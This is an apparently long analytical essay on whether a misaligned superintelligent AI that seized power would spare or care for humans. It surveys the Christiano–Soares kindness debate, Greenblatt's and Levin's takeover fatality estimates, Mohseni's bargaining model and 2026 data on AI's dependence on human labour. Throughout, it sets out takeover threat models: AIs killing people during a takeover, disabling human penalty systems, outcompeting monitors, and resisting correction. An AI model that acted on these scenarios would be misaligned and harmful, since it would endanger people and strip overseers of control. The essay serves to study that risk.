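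Salib and Goldstein think trade can overcome the commitment problem because it increases total output. If trade doubled yearly output to 200 and a war would end the trade, the stronger AI would still expect only 72 from fighting, so it could leave people as much as 128 and do no worse than by going to war. Once it could produce the extra 100 by itself, it would no longer lose those gains by fighting, and its promise would stop being credible at about the time people most needed it.

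### Who would enforce the old terms?

Promises between strangers usually hold because someone stronger than both will enforce them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* mentions consumer protection rules, without which buyers might not dare to pay for goods before receiving them. Nobody could enforce the promises of an AI stronger than everyone else. Mohseni argues that people should fix the terms while they still have leverage, because any later bargain will reflect the AI's greater strength. Agreeing early would get people better terms, but there would still be nobody to enforce them.

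The United States has both broken and kept old treaties with far weaker Native American nations. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled, partly on the basis of treaties, that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but federal troops expelled the Cherokee in 1838. In 2020 the same court held that land promised to the Creek Nation in the nineteenth century was still a reservation for the purposes of federal criminal law, and the government complied. By then the government was bound by courts that its own citizens relied on, and complying required a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the Cherokee land in Georgia would have.

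Thompson suggests that an AI could commit to a fixed tax or a cap on its share, much as rulers have sometimes limited their own powers to encourage their subjects to invest. The AI would have a reason to do this only while it wanted people to invest.

People could also prepare a penalty in advance. Salib and Goldstein suggest an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, which would hurt AIs more than people. This might work until AIs could disable the system or had another source of chips.

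Another possibility is to let machines enforce the agreement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that commitments enforced this way may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. People would then have given up the power to correct any mistakes in the agreement.

The remaining option is to build the promise into the AI itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how a country whose AI systems would let it dominate other countries might convince them that it won't. The country could write respect for their sovereignty into the document that specifies how its AIs should behave. But existing training methods sometimes fail to produce the specified behaviour, and the other countries would need a way to check whether they had worked. People relying on an AI's promise would face both problems, and would have to solve them before the AI became too strong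 to retrain. If they succeeded, the AI would keep its word even when it could gain more by breaking it. It would do so because of its values rather than self-interest or fear of punishment, so Hanson's law would ultimately depend on those values.

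## The view that a small amount of care would be enough

If a strong AI would keep its word only because of its values, people's safety depends on how much it cares about them. Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that very little care might be enough to keep them alive. He was replying to Soares, who had written that an AI would not come to value other creatures' welfare unless its makers worked out how to make it. Christiano agreed that letting AIs take over would be a grave mistake, and thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill billions of people. But he disputed the claim that it would almost certainly kill everyone.

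### Christiano's argument

Christiano guessed that a powerful AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. Most of that gain would come from the month or so it would save by not keeping the Earth habitable.

Delay costs resources because the universe is expanding and galaxies keep slipping out of reach. A spacecraft leaving now at almost the speed of light could reach places up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and each year of waiting shortens that distance by about one light year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share lost in a year is about

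3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 5.5 billion. A month's delay costs about one part in 66 billion.

As the sunlight argument showed, an indifferent AI would not give up even the few resources needed to keep people alive. But Christiano argued that because so few are needed, even a tiny preference for keeping people alive would be enough.

Christiano then considered how people treat creatures weaker than themselves. By "kindness" he meant caring whether the weak creatures that happen to exist get what they want, and he measured it by the share of resources someone would spend to help them. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year. People would spend more than that on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thought they would spend much more than a millionth, which is about $100 million a year, on protecting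 the wishes of weak creatures. People do kill cows, but they get a real benefit from it, and he doubted they would kill them for an arbitrarily small benefit.

Christiano understood Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90 per cent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on kindness. That would make it at least a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. He saw no good reason for such confidence. A mind with many varied preferences has many chances to include a kind one, and training is unlikely to remove a preference that takes almost no resources to satisfy.

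The human record looks worse if we count harm as well as help. In 1844 fishermen killed the last known breeding pair of great auks, on an island off Iceland, to sell them as specimens. Other people might gladly have paid more than the specimens' price to save the species, but a few fishermen were enough to wipe it out. Similarly, if there were many AIs, their average kindness would offer little protection if the least kind could act alone.

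### The objections he answered

One objection is that humanity is a single example. Christiano replied that the alternative, guessing what minds in general are like, rests on even less evidence. A second objection is that people have picked out a quirk of their own and assumed that others share it. He accepted that this would be a fair complaint about a prediction that AIs will like art. But he argued that any species that built a powerful AI would wonder whether it was going to be kind, so people did not choose the question to fit their own case.

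These are good answers to someone who is nearly certain that AIs will not be kind. They don't show that kindness is likely, because finding one kind species would not be very surprising even if only one in ten intelligent species were kind.

Soares argued in *Niceness is unnatural* that many details of human kindness could easily have been different, such as how long patience lasts and which sorts of cheating people are sensitive to. A very different mind's version would differ in these details, and people might not recognise it as kindness. Yudkowsky similarly listed about ten accidents that helped make people kind. For example, our ancestors needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact track of them, and they used empathy to predict what others would do.

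Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from this list. If ten unrelated things each made people a little kinder, other minds would probably have some such things of their own. The total of ten independent parts of equal size also varies, relative to its average, only about a third (1/√10) as much as a single part does, so humans are less likely to be an outlier. But this assumes the parts add up. If a mind needed all ten to be kind at all, and had an even chance of getting each, only one mind in 1,024 would be kind. Christiano thought the parts seemed to add up, but nobody has shown that they do.

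He also saw no reason to think training was less likely than evolution to produce kindness. AIs learn by imitating people, who are often kind, and companies reward them for behaviour that people like. If human kindness to strangers is a misfiring of instincts that evolved to help relatives, kindness in AIs could be a misfiring of their training. Yudkowsky expects the misfiring to produce something other than kindness, much as a taste for energy-rich food led people to ice cream, which their ancestors never ate. Christiano answered that people have stayed kind in conditions very unlike those they evolved in, so AIs might also stay kind in conditions unlike their training. Experiments could help show how far trained behaviour carries over to new situations.

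Christiano was most convinced by an objection about timing. Evolution shaped people's feelings before they were very clever. If it had continued for long enough afterwards, it might have removed any kindness that gave them no advantage. Developers, by contrast, continue to train an AI after it has become clever. Christiano thought this would remove kindness only if kindness was a disadvantage in training, but he agreed that enough training of that kind would eventually remove it. So whether kindness survives depends on the tasks that developers choose. An AI trained to help customers has little to gain from being unkind, but one trained to win price wars or battles may have a lot to gain.

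### What an AI might care about

Soares accepted that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on people in exactly the right way, people alive today might well have an enjoyable future. But he thought there were many ways of caring about weak creatures, most of which would not keep people alive and well. For example, an AI might grant everyone's wishes, and all but the most careful people would die as a result of what they wished for. He also questioned whether an AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up.

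Yudkowsky and Soares give more examples in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or steer their development towards its own strange tastes. It might decide that all living things count almost equally as people, and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous animals. These examples aren't predictions, since they don't expect an AI to care in the first place.

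Soares also doubted that people are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. He thought people who met a young alien civilisation would teach it about friendship rather than do what it asked. Similarly, according to the supplement, even people who love nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that cause agony. An AI that liked people might want to edit them too. Soares wrote in *But why would the AI kill us* that the AI would have to enjoy having people around more than any puppets it could build from the same matter.

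Christiano replied that most people who want to help someone will try something else if the person hates the idea. Soares was more worried about creatures that agreed to each step and ended up somewhere they would never have chosen. He compared them to teenagers with the power to commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy. But the exchange made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them, and he thought the argument supported a chance of at least one in a thousand.

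His examples are better evidence that people would not flourish than that they would die. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, so an AI that cared about people's wishes would probably notice this one, even if it interpreted their other wishes oddly. But an AI could care about humanity without caring about the people alive now, and it might replace them with humans it liked better.

Christiano's argument also implies that small unpleasant preferences, like small kind ones, could decide what happens to people. An AI with a trace of kindness might also enjoy having power over others or making its enemies suffer. Christiano thought spite was less likely in AIs than in people because it would not benefit an AI in training, but he accepted that an AI might have other preferences about people that conflicted with what those people wanted.

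### Caring slightly and paying slightly

Even the right kind of care might be too weak. One critic pointed out that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending even a small share of your resources on it. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, and they cost the same, you will buy only peaches rather than spend 1 per cent of your money on apples.

Suppose an AI can settle a billion galaxies, values each at 1, and values the survival of humanity at 0.01. If sparing people means giving up one galaxy, the AI will not spare them, even though it would lose only a billionth of what it could have. It would spare them only if it valued their survival at more than 1. An AI might instead divide its resources among its concerns in fixed proportions, as a person might leave a thousandth of an estate to a charity. Such an AI would spare people if their share was at least a billionth.

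An AI is more likely to behave in the second way if its goal can be nearly satisfied, so that each extra galaxy is worth less to it than the last. If its goal is open-ended and the billionth galaxy is worth as much as the first, being rich doesn't make it more generous.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered that people often refuse to do harm without calculating what they would gain. He thought even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy. An AI that cared about people in this way would spare them even if its other goals were open-ended. Greenblatt considers this kind of care natural, though not guaranteed, while his critic thinks AIs trained by trial and error are unlikely to have it.

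### Greenblatt's estimates

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. Averaging over all outcomes of such a takeover, he expected about half of the people now living to die. He described the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

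He began with industrial growth, which he thought would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to keep people alive. Keeping them alive would probably delay growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thought this would reduce the AIs' eventual resources by well under a billionth. Saving the Earth itself would take more resources, so an AI that cared only very slightly might keep people in shelters while it boiled the oceans.

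Greenblatt guessed that there was an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. The chance that the AIs have such a motive and that it is enough is therefore

0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7

He then allowed for a 30 per cent chance that the AIs would care much more than this, and for the possibility that they would not want to grow so fast. After these adjustments, he estimated a 25 per cent chance that industrial growth would kill a large fraction of people and a 15 per cent chance that it would kill everyone.

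Some writers think that distant third parties, such as aliens or the operators of a simulation, might reward an AI for sparing people. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) traces this idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Greenblatt's 85 per cent includes this possibility, and he puts the chance that AIs would be kind enough without a reward at only a little over half.

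The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance that AIs would care even a little, for any reason. One reader of the notes put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If we replace 85 per cent with 15 and leave the other figure alone, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls from about 70 per cent to 12. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between these guesses.

### When slight care fails

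A small motive might not be enough if the AI is impatient. An AI that valued everything 5 per cent less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.4 per cent of the total value by waiting a month, which is 4 million times a billionth of that value. Patience therefore helps to protect people here, although in the zinc example it could lead an AI to replace them with machines. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would have less to gain from a takeover and be more willing to make a deal.

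A small amount of care might also fail to save people if several AIs were racing to expand and couldn't agree to slow down. Each might then let people die rather than fall behind, even if every AI would have preferred to save them.

An AI that cared slightly about people might also never act on that care. Human organisations are bad at looking after small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. Greenblatt thinks AIs might do better, and that an AI that understood it wanted people to live would probably act on it.

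### Deaths from conflict

Greenblatt considered two causes of death besides industrial growth. He thought there was a 4 per cent chance that AIs would cause extinction because they wanted to kill people or do something equivalent to them. He also estimated that, if growth did not cause extinction, the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Combining the three causes, he estimated a 25 per cent chance of extinction and, if there was no extinction, an average of 35 per cent of people dying. The expected share of people killed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

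Slight care does little to prevent deaths during the takeover, because the AI has much more at stake in a conflict than a month's delay. Suppose killing most people would raise its chance of winning from 90 to 91 per cent. The killing is then worth 1 per cent of everything the AI hopes to win, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. Even an AI willing to give up a thousandth of its resources to save people would still kill them.

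A wider power gap reduces this danger. An AI that is sure to win has almost nothing to gain from killing people, while one that is only slightly stronger may need to kill many of them or carry out threats to make the rest give in. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. A larger number of rogue AIs would make it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass killing.

Greenblatt thinks an AI takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. He points out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI might need human allies for a while. Critics reply that the leaders of a coup usually want a population to rule, and an AI might not.

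### A higher estimate

John Clark Levin (2026) puts the expected deaths from an AI takeover at around 89 per cent in his LessWrong notes, *John Clark Levin's Shortform*. He thinks people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back desperately, and would either defeat the AI before it became too strong or give it a reason to exterminate them.

Levin therefore expects either few deaths or extinction, with little in between. Armies, hospitals and power grids keep losses down until they fail, and then deaths can rise very quickly. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly work out what it would have to give up to spare people, because today's AIs often seem deluded or malicious when they defy their users.

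But few outcomes in between does not mean that the average must be high, since bloodless takeovers might be common. Levin's overall forecast, which includes futures without a takeover, is as follows:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| AI kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people | 8% |
| AI kills fewer than 1 per cent | 63% |

If half of people die on average in the middle group, the expected share of people killed in the first two groups combined is (29 + 4) / 37, or 89 per cent. This matches Levin's estimate for a takeover, which suggests he thinks hardly any takeover would kill fewer than 1 per cent of people. Greenblatt thinks some would kill almost nobody, which may explain much of the difference between them.

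Levin's argument about resistance is less convincing if the AI has already quietly gained control of the weapons and factories, because people might then be unable to put up a serious fight.

### Survival and control

Christiano and Greenblatt both think a takeover would be very bad even if people survived it. In 2023 Christiano estimated a 20 per cent chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, but a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in that time. The 46 per cent included a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover, and he thought about half of takeovers would leave most people alive.

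In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares still consider it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI would kill everyone. They compare the hope of survival to drinking poison on the chance that a brilliant doctor will save your life but leave you paralysed.

The figures also depend on what counts as survival. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI, without their informed consent, turns them into extremely different people or changes them in a way they would consider as bad as death, so his estimate already includes some of the outcomes that worry Soares. He does not count people as dead if they are alive and well but have no power.

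In 1970 Marvin Minsky said that if computers ever got control, people might never get it back, and that with luck the computers might "keep us as pets". A well-treated pet can have a comfortable life, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds. If an AI spared people because it cared about them slightly, they would be in much the same position as Hume's weak creatures, who held their possessions only by permission. They might be very rich, since a billionth of a billion galaxies is a whole galaxy. But if the AI's preferences changed, or if keeping people alive began to take more resources than it was willing to give up, they would be unable to stop it from taking everything back.

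## Does the stronger side still need the weaker one?

People would depend less on an AI's goodwill if the AI still needed something from them. Those who rely on trade or self-interest to protect people expect a strong AI to keep needing human work for a long time, while those who think that cooperation requires rough equality, or that an indifferent AI would be deadly, expect the need to end. With Mohseni's model, one can work out how much need would be enough.

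### The quantities in the model

People and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. People get a share x, between 0 and 1, and the AI gets the rest. The result depends mainly on five quantities:

- κ, the AI's capability, is how much it could produce of whatever it wants if it had all the resources and people worked for it.
- θ, its independence, is the fraction of that output it would keep without people. At 0 it can produce nothing alone, and at 1 it loses nothing.
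- γ is the damage people could do to the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of κ.
- α, its care, is the weight it gives to people's welfare, from 0 for an indifferent AI to 1 for an AI that wants nothing else.
- x_h is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI.

Before AI, people had all the resources, and their welfare in the model was 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.632. With AI, a share x of the resources gives them welfare of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how many times more productive AI has made resources in human hands. If s is 5, people are as well off as before with a fifth of the resources, so x_h is 0.2. (The paper's charts use an s of 3, which makes x_h a third.) The AI reaches full output only if people get enough to keep them and their institutions working. Suppose this takes a share of 0.05.

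### What an AI without care would pay

An AI with no care and a θ of 0.6 produces 0.6κ if it keeps everything and does without people. If it gives people a share x and they keep working, it produces (1 − x)κ, which is more as long as x is below 0.4. People gain if x is above 0.2. Any share between 0.2 and 0.4 therefore leaves both sides better off than without each other.

In general, such an AI will give up at most 1 − θ, the part of its output that depends on people. Both sides can gain only if

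x_h < 1 − θ

When x_h is 0.2, θ has to be below 0.8. If θ were 0.9, the AI would give up no more than a tenth of the resources, leaving people with about 62 per cent of the welfare they had before AI.

This condition doesn't depend on the AI's capability, κ. With θ at 0.6, an AI whose κ is 10 can produce 6 alone and up to 10 with people. If κ is 1,000, it can produce 600 alone and up to 1,000 with people. Either way, it would lose 40 per cent of its output without them, and will give up as much as 40 per cent of the resources to prevent that. Greater capability therefore removes an AI's reason to share resources with people only if it also lets the AI do without them.

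Comparative advantage guarantees only that θ is below 1, which may not be enough. If people add 3 per cent to the AI's output, the AI will give up at most 3 per cent of the resources in return for their help.

### Peaceful agreements that leave people worse off

Even when both sides could gain from a bargain, people may end up worse off than they were before AI. As in the protection racket, a bargain guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal, and people could not get back what they had before AI by refusing.

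Suppose that without an agreement people would lose half their former welfare, leaving them with 0.316. They might lose it in a war, or because the AI outbid them for land, energy and materials. An AI that could dictate terms would offer them about 7.6 per cent of the resources, just enough to match 0.316. People would do no better by refusing, so they would accept, and would be half as well off as before AI although nobody had attacked them.

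In the model this can happen even if θ is 0 and the AI can produce nothing without people. Such an AI would lose everything if the talks failed, but Mohseni treats bargaining power as a separate quantity, which covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to make commitments. An AI that relied on people for everything might not have many of these advantages.

Mohseni also tested 16,384 combinations of values. Without care, a deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62 per cent of them, but people got such a deal in only 37 per cent. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not forecasts.

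### Leverage from the ability to do damage

People can have leverage over an AI that doesn't need them if they can damage it. The AI will pay up to γ more to avoid the damage, so the condition becomes

x_h < 1 − θ + γ

At full independence, θ is 1 and γ has to be above 0.2, which means people must be able to destroy more than a fifth of what the AI could produce. If they can destroy 3 units of output, that is 30 per cent when κ is 10, but only 0.3 per cent when κ is 1,000.

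Some kinds of damage, though, grow with the target's output. Cutting the power to half of an AI's data centres would reduce its output by about half, however much each one produced. To weaken this kind of leverage, the AI would have to get better at guarding its power supply or arranging a backup, since greater productivity would not help.

An AI that paid people only to prevent damage would be better off if those people did not exist, so Mohseni does not call the relationship mutualism.

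### Who holds the leverage

People bargain as separate parties, so they can undercut each other. Suppose two regions can each supply all the electricity an AI needs. Each had a welfare of 60 before AI and would fall to 30 without a deal. If one region asks for terms that would raise it to 50, the other can offer to settle for 45, and they will keep undercutting each other until they reach 30. The AI then gets its electricity on terms that leave the supplier no better off than it would be without a deal, even if the AI would be helpless without electricity.

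Mohseni concludes that only those who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere have leverage. Emerson's equation gives the same result, since the AI depends on electricity but not on either region. The regions could do better by forming a cartel. They would also do better if several AIs bid for their help, but an indifferent AI would bid at most 1 − θ.

In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as computing. Even if the AI cares about nobody, the elite stays better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92. The other 95 per cent need the AI's level of care, α, to be 0.81 even when θ is only 0.5. The groups differ because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. If the majority matched the elite on both, it would need no care from the AI when θ is 0.5.

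If AI remains a tool, the strong party is whoever controls it, and α is how much they care about everyone else. The computer scientist David Duvenaud said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future in which the powerful no longer need workers to today's resource-rich states, which neglect their citizens because their money doesn't come from taxing work. Norway is an exception because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has used the money for the public. States can therefore have reasons to treat people well besides needing their work, but Norwegians could also vote out a government that kept the money for itself.

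### How much care could replace need

When θ is 1 and γ is 0, people can rely only on the AI's care. Leaving them x_h costs the AI κx_h of its own output, to which it gives a weight of 1 − α. In return, people get welfare of 0.632, to which it gives a weight of α. The exchange is worthwhile to the AI only if α is above

κx_h / (κx_h + 0.632)

This is 0.76 when κ is 10 and 0.997 when κ is 1,000. An AI that can dictate terms has to care a little more to leave people that much, about 0.84 and 0.998 respectively.

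These figures conflict less than they seem to with Christiano's view that very little care would be enough, because he was asking only what it would take to keep people alive. The condition requires the AI to value people's welfare at more than a fraction x_h of what it would value having all the resources for itself. If x_h is 0.2, that is a fifth, whatever κ is. If keeping people alive takes a billionth of the resources, an AI would have to value their survival at just over a billionth of everything else it could have.

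The required α approaches 1 because Mohseni assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable. As the AI becomes more capable, having all the resources is worth more to it, while a given level of human welfare is worth no more than before. When Mohseni repeated the test with goals whose value did not grow with capability, none of the combinations required an α of 0.9 or more, compared with 42 per cent when the goals were insatiable.

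Economic growth alone does not reduce the care required of an AI with an open-ended goal. If people's needs stay the same, x_h falls only as fast as κ rises, so κx_h does not change. For example, if κ rises from 10 to 1,000 while s rises from 5 to 500, the minimum α stays at 0.76. Growth helps if people also learn to live well on less, but they need some land, food and energy however good their technology becomes.

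AIs that care about people would also have to survive competition with AIs that don't. Mohseni assumes that AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, so one that keeps everything can grow faster than one that shares. Suppose caring AIs leave people 20 per cent of their resources, while monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs and take 30 per cent of theirs. An uncaring AI then expects to lose 15 per cent, which is less than a caring one gives up, so uncaring AIs spread. Developers could prevent this by choosing which AIs to copy, as long as they could tell which ones cared.

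### Rival resources and the choice of baseline

In the model, the AI lacks whatever people have. Mohseni accepts that an AI would leave people no worse off than before if it could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them.

But today's AI companies build where people live and compete with them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*, reports that American contractors who work on houses lost 27,800 jobs in the year to November 2026, while those who wire data centres, factories and offices added 80,600. Data centre developers can pay electricians and plumbers more than homebuilders can, and may outbid them for land. The construction economist Ken Simonson attributes the slump in homebuilding mostly to mortgage rates and house prices, so data centres are at most part of the cause, but this competition can still keep a family from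 getting a house even though the company has nothing against them.

Being as well off as before AI is also a much higher standard than staying alive. If θ is between 0.8 and 0.95, an AI that does not care about people still gains by giving them the 5 per cent of resources that keeps them working. People who got only that would have about 35 per cent of their former welfare, but they would be alive, so the end of mutualism need not mean extinction.

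Other people would want both a comfortable life and the power to correct the AI. Mohseni shows that the AI must then care about people to some degree, even if its goals are easy to satisfy, because correction would stop it from pursuing them. The more likely people are to use that power, the more the AI must care about them to accept it.

### How far AI depends on people in 2026

The assumption that independence rises with capability is easier to test than the others. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, used her newsletter Planned Obsolescence to propose the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population, meaning one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AIs are nowhere near this today. If people stopped working, power stations would fail and data centres would shut down, so θ is close to 0.

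Nobody has counted how many people AI needs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss Cotra's guess that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people.

AI's dependence on people is falling fastest in software. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, states that AI produces more than 90 per cent of the code added to the codebase of the AI company Anthropic. Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by AI rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent. People still set the broad direction and approve major decisions. But Anthropic reports that its AI sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input, which gives the company a reason to remove people from the process.

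Making chips still takes much human skill. Taiwan produces most of the advanced chips used for AI, and the head of TSMC, its largest chipmaker, said in June that talent was the company's biggest shortage, according to AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026). A leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars and, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), needs specialised know-how to produce enough working chips to be profitable. That know-how is hard to reproduce elsewhere. Hsiao (2026), in *US chip factory buildout faces possible delays*, reports that the United States could be short of nearly 157,000 workers for its new chip plants by 2030.

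Timothy Lee, a journalist who covers AI, imagines everyone in the chip industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies could profitably train AIs on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out much of it by trial and error.

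Data centres also need builders. *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that each megawatt of AI data centre capacity takes about 1,800 hours of electricians' work. A one-gigawatt site would therefore keep about 900 electricians busy for a year. CSIS expects the United States to need between 63,000 and more than 140,000 extra skilled workers by 2030. According to Oxford Economics, the power stations and transmission lines that AI depends on need many of the same trades.

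This shortage gives electricians some leverage. Osmonbekov cites figures showing that pay rose 6.7 per cent in the year to early 2026 at American electrical contractors that don't work on homes, compared with 2.6 per cent at those that do. But the shortage will last only until enough people train as electricians or machines can do the wiring.

Local residents have some leverage too. The University of Florida reports that at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, were blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. But proposals for statewide bans failed in New Hampshire and Wisconsin, and Maine's governor vetoed one. A town that rejects a data centre is in much the same position as one of the two regions selling electricity, because the developer can go elsewhere.

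### Robots and the last few tasks

An AI that wanted to do without people would need machines for mining, building and repairs. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives a Chinese industry count of over 40,000 from China alone. But IDC estimates that about 70 per cent of the robots it counted went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres.

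Most robots that have jobs perform a single task. One model has moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia, which is not many for a large distribution centre. Chinese clothing factories are testing robots that separate pieces of fabric, and the maker claims a 97 per cent success rate with one type of fabric. The maker's general manager says in *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily, 2026) that the robots still can't run an entire production flow without people. He expects factories to start using them for several coordinated tasks on a large scale between 2028 and 2030.

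Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Cotra believes that robots are limited mainly by their AI, which is improving quickly, or that AIs might invent something better than robots. Lee points to the sensitivity of human hands and to how often robots break down. Both think it will matter how many humanoid robots factories make and how well the robots' hands work.

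Lee also expects that it will often be cheaper to build a machine that does 95 to 99 per cent of a job and pay a person to do the rest. If the rest is essential, θ could stay near 0 until machines can do almost everything, and then rise suddenly. The number of automated tasks would therefore be a poor guide to how soon people will lose their leverage.

Most people could lose their bargaining power well before AI stops needing human labour. AI might one day need only a thousand unskilled workers, wearing cameras and earpieces so that it could tell them what to do. It would still depend completely on human labour, but it could replace any worker who refused. Lee doubts that so few would be enough, because mines, forests and telephone lines are spread all over the world and each needs somebody nearby. Cotra wants researchers to track how many workers AI would need, since an AI that needed only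 a few thousand might find enough willing helpers, or force people to help.

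## What ants, elephants and bacteria show

A strong party can need a weak one and still not bargain with it, as farmers' reliance on oxen for thousands of years shows. The power gap between people and other species is also far wider than between any two human groups. Writers on AI therefore often use animals to guess how a superintelligence would treat people, though they disagree about how reliable the comparison is.

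### Who uses the ant comparison, and for what

Stephen Hawking used ants to explain how an AI could be dangerous without being malicious. In answers that Max Tegmark reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015), he wrote that you probably don't step on ants out of spite, but if you're running a hydroelectric project and your reservoir is going to flood an anthill, "too bad for the ants". Tegmark tells the same story in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*.

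According to the Future of Life Institute, the writer Sam Harris said in a 2016 talk that people don't hate ants, but "annihilate them without a qualm" when ants seriously conflict with human goals. In a film released in 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that people are fond of animals but don't ask their permission before building a highway between two cities. He expected AIs acting on their own behalf to treat people the same way by default.

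Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026) describes a news anchor who told Nate Soares that when she finds an ant in her kitchen, she kills it and puts down poison so that others won't settle there. Hawking's engineer has no use for the anthill and would be just as happy if it were somewhere else, but the anchor wants the ants gone. She is hostile to them in the sense used here, although she bears them no grudge.

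These examples show that the strong can do great harm without hatred, which few people dispute, but not how often this happens. A 2022 estimate put the number of ants at about 20 quadrillion, or about 2.5 million for each person, so human indifference has not been a disaster for ants as a whole.

But ants are tiny, breed fast and live almost everywhere on land. People are large and take nearly 20 years to grow up, and large, slow-growing animals have often done badly when a stronger species arrived. The moa, flightless birds that could weigh over 200 kilograms, died out within about two centuries of people settling in New Zealand. Someone who compares people to moa will be more worried than someone who compares them to ants or, as the EA Forum essay does, to plankton.

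### Grace on what ants could sell

People also often use the comparison to argue that a powerful AI wouldn't trade with humans, since humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks they wrongly assume that ants have nothing humans want, or that humans could simply take what they want from ants.

Ants could do a lot of useful work. Grace suggests they could clean pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, dig tunnels, carry glue into cracks, or look for smoke inside a wall. People can't get this work by force, which only lets them kill the ants and take their dirt and a few crumbs of food.

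Grace also estimates what the ants would charge. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. Foraging ants usually bring home more than they eat, so the colony might want more than it needs to survive, say $5 a day.

To estimate what a colony could do for about $5 a day, Grace starts from meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony needs three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, it moves about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a bread roll of about 50 grams. The colony could therefore clean the floor for that price, while a human cleaner in the United States charges about $35 an hour.

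At those rates, a person who swept the floor in under nine minutes would be cheaper, so the ants' advantage is small for this job. But Grace chose sweeping as one of the tasks where ants have the least advantage over people. A person would need much longer to clean the inside of a pipe.

So why don't people hire ants? Grace argues that they can't tell ants what they want done or that they would pay for it. Ants may also lack the necessary concepts, or the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. If people could only tell the ants in a house that leaving would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. (The ants still couldn't ask for much honey, since people would pay no more than the price of getting rid of them some other way, and ant poison is cheap.)

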